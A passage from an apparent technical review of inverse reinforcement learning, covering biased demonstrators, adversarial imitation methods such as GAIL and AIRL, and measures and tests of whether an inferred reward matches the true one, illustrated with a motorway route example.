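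The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal player and mixed in a growing share of the imitated human behaviour. The error in the pad's position shrank as that share grew, and there was no sign that a small remaining error in the model could cause a large error in the reward.

This is encouraging, but improvements to a model are usually less smooth than mixing in the right answer. If a second bias had been cancelling out the players' misjudgement of gravity, a researcher who corrected only for the misjudgement could make the inferred position less accurate. The program also had only one number to infer, so potential shaping could not occur.

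All of these tests measured error in the reward. Hong and colleagues chose not to bound the loss in performance because, without limits on the environments where the reward will be used, some environment can always magnify a small error.

### Biases that reveal a preference

A short-sighted driver can reveal more about what she wants than a far-sighted one. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated a driver merging into traffic under four possible rewards. The far-sighted driver merged between the same two cars under all four, but the short-sighted driver tried to overtake by going off the road when she cared enough about speed.

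The table shows how much a program learned from drivers who planned different numbers of steps ahead. Complete information would measure about 1.39. The similarity is 1 if the inferred weights have the same proportions as the true ones, and the return is the normalised true reward that a planner earned using the inferred weights.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained | Similarity to true weights | Return |
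|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The most far-sighted driver's behavior revealed almost nothing about her reward, and the inferred weights were mostly wrong, but planning with them still earned a return of 0.856. With the least far-sighted driver, the weights were almost perfect but the return was lower than in the middle row, so the planner probably caused some of the loss.

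A program can benefit from a demonstrator's bias only if its model of the demonstrator includes that bias. In random decision problems with 64 possible rewards, Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased demonstrator as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A program that assumes she considered both will infer that the larger one is worth little more than the small one.

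The measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program assigns to the true reward. Assigning equal probability to 64 rewards scores about 4.2, while assigning the true reward a one-in-a-million probability scores 13.8. "Worse than ignoring the demonstrations" therefore means that the program concentrated its probability on the wrong rewards. Giving the program the correct type of bias was often enough to avoid this, even when the specified strength was wrong.

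### Learning the biases from data

Engineers rarely know which biases a demonstrator will have. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn these biases with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and predicts what the demonstrator will do.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a demonstrator's rewards and way of planning cannot both be inferred from behavior without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on all similar maps. This doesn't rule out a demonstrator who consistently seeks the worst outcome, so they also assumed either that the engineer knows the demonstrator's reward on some of the maps or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. To apply the second of these alternatives, they trained a network that models the demonstrator's planning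 to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted it together with the rewards.

They tested this with 8,000 simulated demonstrations on grids of 14 by 14 squares. The twelve kinds of demonstrator were an optimal one, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each of these six. The middle three columns show how much true reward an optimal planner earned by using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows how often the program predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

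| Method | Optimal demonstrator | Noisy demonstrator | Average of all twelve | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 87.3 | 8.5 | 67.0 | 61.3 |
| Network, assumes noisily optimal | 73.9 | 90.7 | 79.7 | 59.8 |
| Network learns biases, some rewards known | 86.9 | 91.4 | 89.5 | 62.0 |
| Network learns biases, starts near optimal | 88.5 | 91.3 | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Network learns biases, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
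| Exact planning instead of a network | 98.1 | 8.7 | 71.9 | 25.7 |

The network without a near-optimal start predicted the demonstrator's actions best, even though the walls had moved, but its inferred rewards were almost worthless. The network and the reward only had to explain the behaviour together, so the reward was no longer meaningful when used with a different planner. Exact planning inferred an excellent reward for the optimal demonstrator, but its predictions were only slightly better than picking one of the five actions at random, partly because several actions are often equally good.

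Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases helped, but that this gain was smaller than the loss from using an approximate network in place of exact planning. This holds for the six demonstrators without noise, for which exact planning earned between 87.5 and 98.9 per cent even though it ignored their biases. For the plain noisy demonstrator it earned 8.7 per cent, so in this test ignoring noise was much worse than ignoring a systematic bias.

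The grids limited the harm that a demonstrator's bias could do. Shah and colleagues point out that a planner needs only the location of the best square to do well, and a biased demonstrator who eventually gets there reveals that location. Bias would probably do more harm in a task where the route matters as much as the destination.

### Getting more from poor demonstrators

Another way to learn from unskilled demonstrators is to have someone rank their demonstrations from worst to best, as Brown and colleagues proposed in 2019. The program looks for a reward that puts the demonstrations in the same order, and a planner can then try to do better than the best of them.

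Suppose three drivers make the same trip in 16, 14 and 12 minutes, with four, three and two left turns. A program that imitates their average takes 14 minutes. If someone ranks the third driver best and the first worst, the program can infer that even fewer minutes and turns would be better, and look for a 10-minute route with one turn. But minutes and turns fall together in these trips, so the ranking does not show which of them matters. The ranking also depends on the judgement of whoever supplied it. The Stanford team crudely ranked demonstrations in this way when it selected the pilot's best helicopter flights.

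Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, instead infer the reward from how a demonstrator improves. They assume the reward is linear in known features and the demonstrator changes each policy parameter in proportion to how much a small change in it would raise the total reward.

For example, suppose a new driver has two habits. Strengthening the first slightly saves a minute per trip, while strengthening the second by the same amount saves a minute and avoids a left turn. After some practice, the first habit has grown by 0.2 and the second by 0.5. Saving a minute accounts for 0.2 of the change in each, so avoiding a turn must account for the other 0.3. One left turn is therefore as bad for her as an extra 1.5 minutes of travel.

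Inferring a driver's reward from how she improves works while she is still bad at driving, but not once she is perfect, because she no longer changes. Potential shaping doesn't affect how she improves, so the engineer still needs features that exclude it. If she changes a habit because an instructor told her to, the inferred reward will reflect the instructor's priorities instead of hers.

Ramponi and colleagues proved that the error in the weights shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded trajectories. Observing more stages of learning helps less, because some of the error comes from estimating the effect of each habit, and only more data from each stage can reduce that part.

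### When the learner cannot do what the expert did

Sometimes a robot cannot reproduce even excellent demonstrations. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a humanoid robot with different proportions from a person and a self-driving car that cannot read hand gestures at a junction. The learner cannot avoid making some mistakes, and it needs practice to find out which ones are serious.

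In the worst case, this takes an impractical amount of practice. A theorem by Jia and colleagues shows that some tasks with H steps and two actions at each step require on the order of 2ᴴ queries to the expert or a simulator, even if the expert reveals the long-term value of any action the learner asks about. For a 20-step task, that is about a million queries.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give a condition that avoids this. In the situations the expert visits, the learner must have some available policy that improves on its current one almost as much as the best possible actions would, for every reward under consideration. Any shortfall adds to the loss in proportion to the length of the task, whereas the errors of a program that only copies actions can grow with the square of the length. The condition doesn't cover a cliff edge, where nobody can recover from a single mistake.

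They also studied where practice should begin. An earlier method starts each practice attempt from a situation the expert visited, which saves time if the learner can get there. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. Of the methods that practised, only theirs, which started from situations along a route the robot could follow, solved the maze.

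The researchers took those situations from the best policy available to the robot, which gave the program a large hint about the solution. An engineer who already had that policy would not need to learn it, and one who didn't would have to use something poorer, such as the robot's own mediocre attempts. The method also sped up learning when the researchers changed the lengths of a simulated robot's limbs and the range of its joints, while programs that copied the expert's actions did badly.

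These results measure only task performance. The reward in this method is a classifier that learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. If a barrier forces the learner to take another route, the classifier can always use the route to distinguish the two, and may keep rewarding places that the learner cannot reach. Such a reward can be useful for practice without describing what the expert wanted.

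### Measured errors against the worst cases

Most of the measured errors were far smaller than the theorems allow. Viano and colleagues' learners got worse gradually as their environment diverged from the demonstrator's, and Hong and colleagues saw no sudden jumps in the inferred reward. One reason is that these demonstrators, unlike those in the worst-case proofs, were not designed to mislead the learner. Another is that many of the tests left little to infer. Hong and colleagues' learner had to infer only a single number, and the learner in Chan and colleagues' random problems had to pick from at most 64 candidates.

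Shah and colleagues' program was much less constrained, since it could give each of 196 squares any reward. Their results came closest to the worst cases, with inferred rewards that earned 2.6 or 8.5 per cent of the maximum. The demonstrators in those tests were quite ordinary. In one test the program did not assume that the demonstrator was competent, and in the other it treated random slips as deliberate choices. An engineer can guard against both errors by assuming a competent but noisy demonstrator, as maximum-entropy IRL does. The network that used this assumption earned at least 70 per cent of the maximum with every kind of demonstrator Shah and colleagues tested.

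## Tests of the reward itself: does good imitation show it was recovered?

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the network that best predicted demonstrators' actions inferred almost worthless rewards. Most field projects would have missed such a failure because they measured behaviour: how much of a driver's route a program matched, how far a helicopter strayed from its target, how often a car hit something, or whether a robot finished its task. On these measures, two rewards that lead to the same behaviour get the same score, however different they are.

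### A new motorway

Suppose every road in a region has a speed limit of 50 km/h and there is no traffic. Each kilometre takes 1.2 minutes, so the shortest route is always the quickest. One program infers that drivers minimise distance and another that they minimise time, and both match every recorded trip.

A 15 km motorway with a limit of 100 km/h then opens between two towns already joined by a 10 km road. The motorway takes 9 minutes and the road takes 12. Drivers will switch to the motorway if they care about time and stay on the road if they care about distance. No imitation score on the old network could have shown which route they would choose.

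Noise in the drivers' choices doesn't help separate the weight on distance from the weight on time. Let the cost of a route be w_d for each kilometre plus w_t for each minute. Each kilometre on the old roads takes 1.2 minutes and so costs w_d + 1.2w_t, and only this sum affects behaviour. On these roads, a driver with w_d = 1.2 and w_t = 0 has the same costs as one with w_d = 0 and w_t = 1, so under Ziebart and colleagues' rule both choose every route with the same probability. Once the motorway opens, the first driver takes it on about 0.25 per cent of trips and the second on 95 per cent.

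A few recorded trips past the motorway would settle the question, but an average score over all test trips might not. If one trip in 100 involves this choice, a program that minimises distance can still match the other 99.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general relation between the two kinds of error. It applies to noisily optimal demonstrators whose reward is linear in known features. With enough demonstrations, and up to constant factors,

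imitation error ≈ (1/β) × (ŵ − w)ᵀ H (ŵ − w)

Here the imitation error is the divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learner's, w and ŵ are the true and inferred weights, and β is the noise level. The matrix H measures how strongly behaviour responds to each change in the weights. On the old roads, raising w_d by 1.2 while lowering w_t by 1 does not change behaviour, so H is zero in that direction and the imitation error stays at zero however far the weights move along it.

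Both sides of the relation shrink in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. More data therefore improves the imitation and the estimate of the part of the reward that can be inferred from behaviour, but leaves the rest as uncertain as before.

### Imitation without a usable reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone should infer a reward if the goal is only to imitate. They proved that fitting an unrestricted reward and then optimising it, with a bonus for randomness, gives a policy that takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does. The program adjusts the reward for each state and action until these frequencies match.

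Their method, GAIL, optimizes this match directly. It trains a policy together with a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates whether a state and action came from the expert or the learner. The policy receives more reward for actions the discriminator attributes to the expert.

Suppose the expert takes the motorway on 80 per cent of trips and the learner on 50 per cent. If the discriminator is given equal numbers of trips from each, it should attribute a motorway trip to the expert with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62 per cent, and a trip on the ordinary road with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29 per cent. The learner therefore gets more reward on the motorway and starts to take it more often. When it takes the motorway on 80 per cent of trips, both probabilities are 50 per cent and both routes give the same reward.

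Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes the discriminator unsuitable as a reward. After perfect imitation, it is as uninformative as a reward of zero everywhere. If imitation is imperfect, the discriminator still contains some information, but about how the expert differs from the latest learner rather than what the expert wants.

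GAIL is nevertheless good at imitation. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, using experts they had trained on known rewards. On most of the harder tasks, it almost always got at least 70 per cent of the way from random behaviour to the expert's performance. It matched the expert at controlling a simulated humanoid with every amount of data they tried, while a program that copied the expert's actions never got beyond 60 per cent. Copying did better on a simple reaching task. Matching the expert's totals on a fixed list of features, as Abbeel and Ng do, did worse than random actions at controlling a four-legged robot.

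Villin and colleagues tested GAIL's reward by having a planner use it in new environments. In their random decision problems, GAIL's worst loss averaged 26.6 on the "even" set and 96.1 on the "uneven" one, compared with 15.1 and 20.0 for copying actions. When all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well in those environments, so testing only there would have given a researcher no reason to prefer one method to another.

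### Separating the reward from the dynamics

Fu and colleagues designed *adversarial IRL* (AIRL) to produce a reward that transfers. Their discriminator has a particular form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the learner's probability of taking action a in state s, and f is the function that the program learns. After perfect imitation D is again one half, but this now requires exp(f) to equal π(a | s), so f still contains information.

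If f can be any function of the state and action, however, the learned reward is of little use, because it is just the logarithm of the expert's action probability. This is one of the rewards that Cao and colleagues' theorem allows. A new learner with this reward will try to repeat the expert's actions even when something blocks the expert's route.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

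f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The reward g depends only on the current state, and h absorbs the potential shaping. After training, the engineer keeps g and discards h.

This works because most shaping terms depend on where the agent goes next. If a driver can go from O to either A or B, a shaping term at O can be independent of that choice only if the potential is the same at A and B. Fu and colleagues call two such states linked, and if A is linked to B and B to C, they also count A and C as linked. The *decomposability condition* requires all states to be linked, in which case the potential must be the same everywhere and shaping adds only a constant. If this condition holds, the dynamics are deterministic, and the true reward depends only on the state, then g equals the true reward plus a constant.

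In random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, AIRL recovered the true reward in this sense. The recovered reward also led to optimal behaviour when the dynamics changed, while a reward that could depend on actions led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

They then trained an agent in a maze where it had to go round the left side of a wall, and moved the wall so that it had to go round the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the agent to the goal. The other methods encouraged it to follow the old path, which was now blocked.

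The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot with its two front legs disabled and shrunk. The table lists its scores beside those from a separate imitation test on an ordinary robot. Higher scores are better, but scores in different columns are not comparable.

| Method | Imitation, ordinary robot | Transfer, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 1,537.9 | 315.5 |
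| GAIL | 1,358.7 | −58.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 1,089.3 | 130.3 |

AIRL transferred better than GAIL, even though GAIL imitated better. The robot trained on AIRL's reward learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, while the robot using GAIL's policy did not move forwards. GAIL was at a disadvantage because its old policy was reused without retraining, but retraining alone was not enough, since other methods that trained a new policy on their inferred rewards also failed. The robot still scored less than half as much with AIRL's reward as with the true reward.

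The state-only restriction can also make imitation worse. On a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on actions and 891.9 with a state-only reward. A state-only reward cannot, for example, directly penalise effort.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state would not have helped with the motorway either. If the state is the road a driver is on, distance and time are both state-only rewards. The old trips don't distinguish them because every road on those trips has the same speed limit, not because of shaping.

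### When adversarial IRL does not transfer

A change that improves imitation can make the reward worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested AIRL with two algorithms for training the policy. Soft actor-critic gives the learner a bonus for random behaviour, while proximal policy optimisation, as they analysed it, does not. On four simulated robots, AIRL imitated better with soft actor-critic and came close to the experts' performance.

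The rewards it learned this way transferred poorly to altered mazes and to robots with disabled or lengthened legs. Rewards learned with proximal policy optimisation worked almost as well as the true reward, provided the researchers switched to soft actor-critic to train the new policy.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a proof that soft actor-critic adds an extra term to the inferred reward. The term depends on how the expert behaves in the original environment, so it is wrong in a new one. But the proof assumes that the learner gets a bonus for randomness and the expert does not. The extra term therefore comes from a mismatch between the expert and the behavioural model, and might disappear if the expert also got the bonus.

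It is also hard to check whether an environment meets AIRL's conditions. Fu and colleagues wrote that all their test environments satisfied decomposability. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) could not determine whether standard simulated robots and Atari games do. It gives a simple example of an environment that does not, in which the agent can only move back and forth between two places. The agent never has a choice, so its behaviour cannot show which place it prefers. That preference would matter if the agent could later stay in one place.

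Zhang and colleagues propose replacing decomposability with a condition on P, the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy. The condition is that P − I, where I is the identity matrix, has rank one less than the number of states. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this holds naturally when there are very many states.

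Meeting the rank condition does not guarantee that behaviour identifies the reward. The two-place loop also meets it, yet any state-only reward fits the behaviour there. With two states, P − I has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so it has the required rank of one. But the matrix averages over the expert's actions, so it loses the comparison between actions that reveals a preference.

### Distances between rewards

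Researchers who know the true reward can compare it directly with the inferred one. The comparison should ignore harmless differences such as scale and potential shaping. Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC that does this. It first replaces each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

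where S and S′ are random states, A is a random action and E is the average over them. Any potential shaping cancels out of this expression. If ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, then

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if one adjusted reward is a positive multiple of the other, and 1 if it is a negative multiple.

On the old road network, every road's time is 1.2 times its distance, so ρ is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0. Comparing the rewards directly therefore also fails to show the difference unless the comparison includes the motorway. EPIC's random states can also include impossible moves, such as a jump between distant towns, for which a program may not have learned a sensible reward.

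*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards that use the actual dynamics. These distances remove shaping and redistribution, rescale each reward to a standard size and measure how far apart the rescaled rewards are. For a single choice between two routes, removing shaping amounts to subtracting the average reward from each route's reward.

| Reward | Original values (10 km road, 15 km route) | After subtracting the average | After rescaling |
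|---|---|---|---|
| Least distance | −10, −15 | 2.5, −2.5 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Least time, if the 15 km route is a motorway | −12, −9 | −1.5, 1.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Least time, if it is an ordinary road | −12, −18 | 3, −3 | 0.71, −0.71 |

With the motorway, the two rewards end up as exact opposites, so their distance is 1, the maximum. With an ordinary road, they end up identical, so their distance is 0. Skalse and Abate's theorems about changed dynamics use distances of this kind.

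Field projects usually can't use these measures to check whether they recovered the true reward, because they don't know what it is. STARC also needs an accurate model of the dynamics. Motional's reward scores whole trajectories instead of single steps, so an engineer would have to adapt either measure to it.

Engineers could still compare two rewards inferred from different halves of the data or by different methods. A large distance between them would show that at least one was wrong. In the table tennis study, for instance, two methods gave opposite signs to the same feature. A small distance would be weaker evidence that both were right, since they could share the same mistake.

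### Retraining on the inferred reward

Another test is to discard the learned policy, freeze the reward and train a new policy from scratch. Many programs improve the reward and the policy together, so they correct the reward mainly in the situations that the current policy reaches. A new policy may pass through other situations as it learns. Finn and colleagues' pouring robot, for example, did much worse when it learned from a cost function that had been learned earlier.

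In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether rewards learned from preferences could be used to train new policies. Some rewards failed, both in small decision problems and in simulated control tasks. How badly they failed depended on the design of the reward model and the trajectories used to train it. McKinney and colleagues argue that researchers should run retraining tests more often, because testing only the policy trained alongside the reward can miss these failures.

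*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran such a test on flawed rewards that it had corrected using feedback. New policies performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, so the paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps. This may be good practical advice, but a reward that correctly described the goal would not normally need such a limit.

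Retraining on the old roads would not expose the mistake about the motorway, because either reward would produce a policy that matched the drivers. The test has to include changed conditions, as Fu and colleagues' maze did, and a way to tell what good behaviour is in them, such as the true reward, new demonstrations or a human judge. It also needs a simulator if a half-trained policy could damage the vehicle or hurt someone.

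A wrong reward may even pass a test under changed conditions. In simple grid worlds, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted rewards directly to the true reward on an expert's transitions. One learned reward closely matched the true reward on those transitions but gave very different values in another environment. In one case, adding a second goal distorted the learned reward, but the reward still produced a good policy. In another case, the learned reward would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal.

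A learned reward is unusually easy to test in route planning. An engineer could fit a reward to trips made before a motorway opened, then use it to predict the trips drivers made afterwards. The engineer could check the predictions against those later trips without knowing the drivers' true reward.

### Recent studies that measure both

Several studies from 2026 report more than the robot's performance. *SynIL* (2026), which learns from imperfect demonstrations, reports both policy scores and the correlation between its estimated reward and the true one. Across seven sets of simulated robot data, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.996. The lowest was for a walking robot, where the estimate accounted for only about a third of the variation in the true reward. These correlations compare total rewards over 200 steps, so even a very high one does not show that the program rewarded the right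 moments within those steps.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) presents its main results under the heading of reward recovery. For a maze and a simulated kitchen, however, it measures how successfully an agent performs when it uses the reward. For two harder manipulation tasks, it checks whether the reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. This check comes closer to testing the reward itself, but both rewards in the motorway example would pass it on the old roads, where shorter trips are always quicker.

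*IR³* (2026), a study of language models, tries to reconstruct the reward used to train a model. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards had win rates of 45.8 to 49.2 per cent against the originals, where 50 per cent would mean a judge could not tell them apart. The study still warns that a reward can correlate well with the true one on average but differ where it most affects training.

In their maze experiment, Villin and colleagues reported both the loss in performance and the error in the weights, after removing any added constant. Such experiments can show which methods recover rewards, at least from demonstrators who follow the assumed behavioural model.

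### Does the reward have to be right?

Many engineers, such as Ratliff and colleagues and Abbeel and Ng, would reply that they never set out to recover anyone's reward. On this view, a reward is a compact way to generalise from demonstrations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, gives the example of learning from an expert's routes through a city. It says that IRL generalises better than copying actions, but acknowledges that several rewards may fit the demonstrations.

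Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theory helps explain when a compact reward is an advantage. If a reward with d weights can explain the expert's behavior and the dynamics are deterministic, the imitation error is roughly proportional to d divided by the number of demonstrations. Copying actions achieves the same rate if d weights can also describe the policy directly. IRL therefore needs less data when the reward is simpler than the policy, as when one set of road costs works for every destination.

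They also prove that copying actions is equivalent to IRL when the allowed rewards are the logarithms of the action probabilities of the policies under consideration. So a program that outputs a reward has not necessarily learned anything beyond a policy.

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans (2017) argue that accurate predictions are not enough if the reward will guide decisions in new situations. A wrong model of a person can predict her observed actions well and still be wrong about what she wants. They discuss people who know things the model leaves out, have biases, or make long-term plans. Someone who studies every evening may enjoy studying or may only want to pass an exam. A few weeks of observation might not show which, and a helper who wrongly assumed she enjoyed it could keep giving her textbooks after the exam.

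For such uses, the recovered reward has to reflect the agent's actual reasons for acting. Shehab and colleagues similarly see little value in recovering just any reward that fits the behavior. They point out that an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

The engineers' best reply is that a reward only has to be accurate enough for the decisions it will guide. In the motorway example, the motorway costs less if

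15w_d + 9w_t < 10w_d + 12w_t

which simplifies to 5w_d < 3w_t. A planner can recommend the right route without knowing the exact weights, as long as it gets this comparison right. If it gets it wrong, engineers can see that drivers are ignoring the recommendation, add the new trips to the data and refit the reward.

The critics can answer that the old trips contain no information about this comparison, so even a perfect fit to them would not reveal the problem. The advantage of a reward is supposed to be that it generalises, and a defence that relies on new demonstrations for each new situation gives up much of that. Engineers also don't know in advance which comparisons a future road or task will require.

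Lazzati and Metelli define a separate loss for each use of a reward, which can make the disagreement more precise. For imitation, the loss is the difference in total reward between the learner and the demonstrator. For planning under new dynamics, it is how far the plan falls short of the best possible plan under those dynamics. For learning the reward itself, it is the distance between the learned reward and the true one. Data that is sufficient for imitation may be useless for the other two. They write that reward learning has so far succeeded mainly in imitation and in designing rewards, and they consider ambiguity the main obstacle to other uses.

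I find the engineers' reply convincing for route planning, where mistakes usually do little harm and new trips come in every day. It is much less convincing for a truck in an emergency that no expert has demonstrated, because the first mistake could kill someone. Aurora's engineers write explicit rules for many such situations instead of trusting the learned reward, which suggests that in practice they accept much of the critics' argument.
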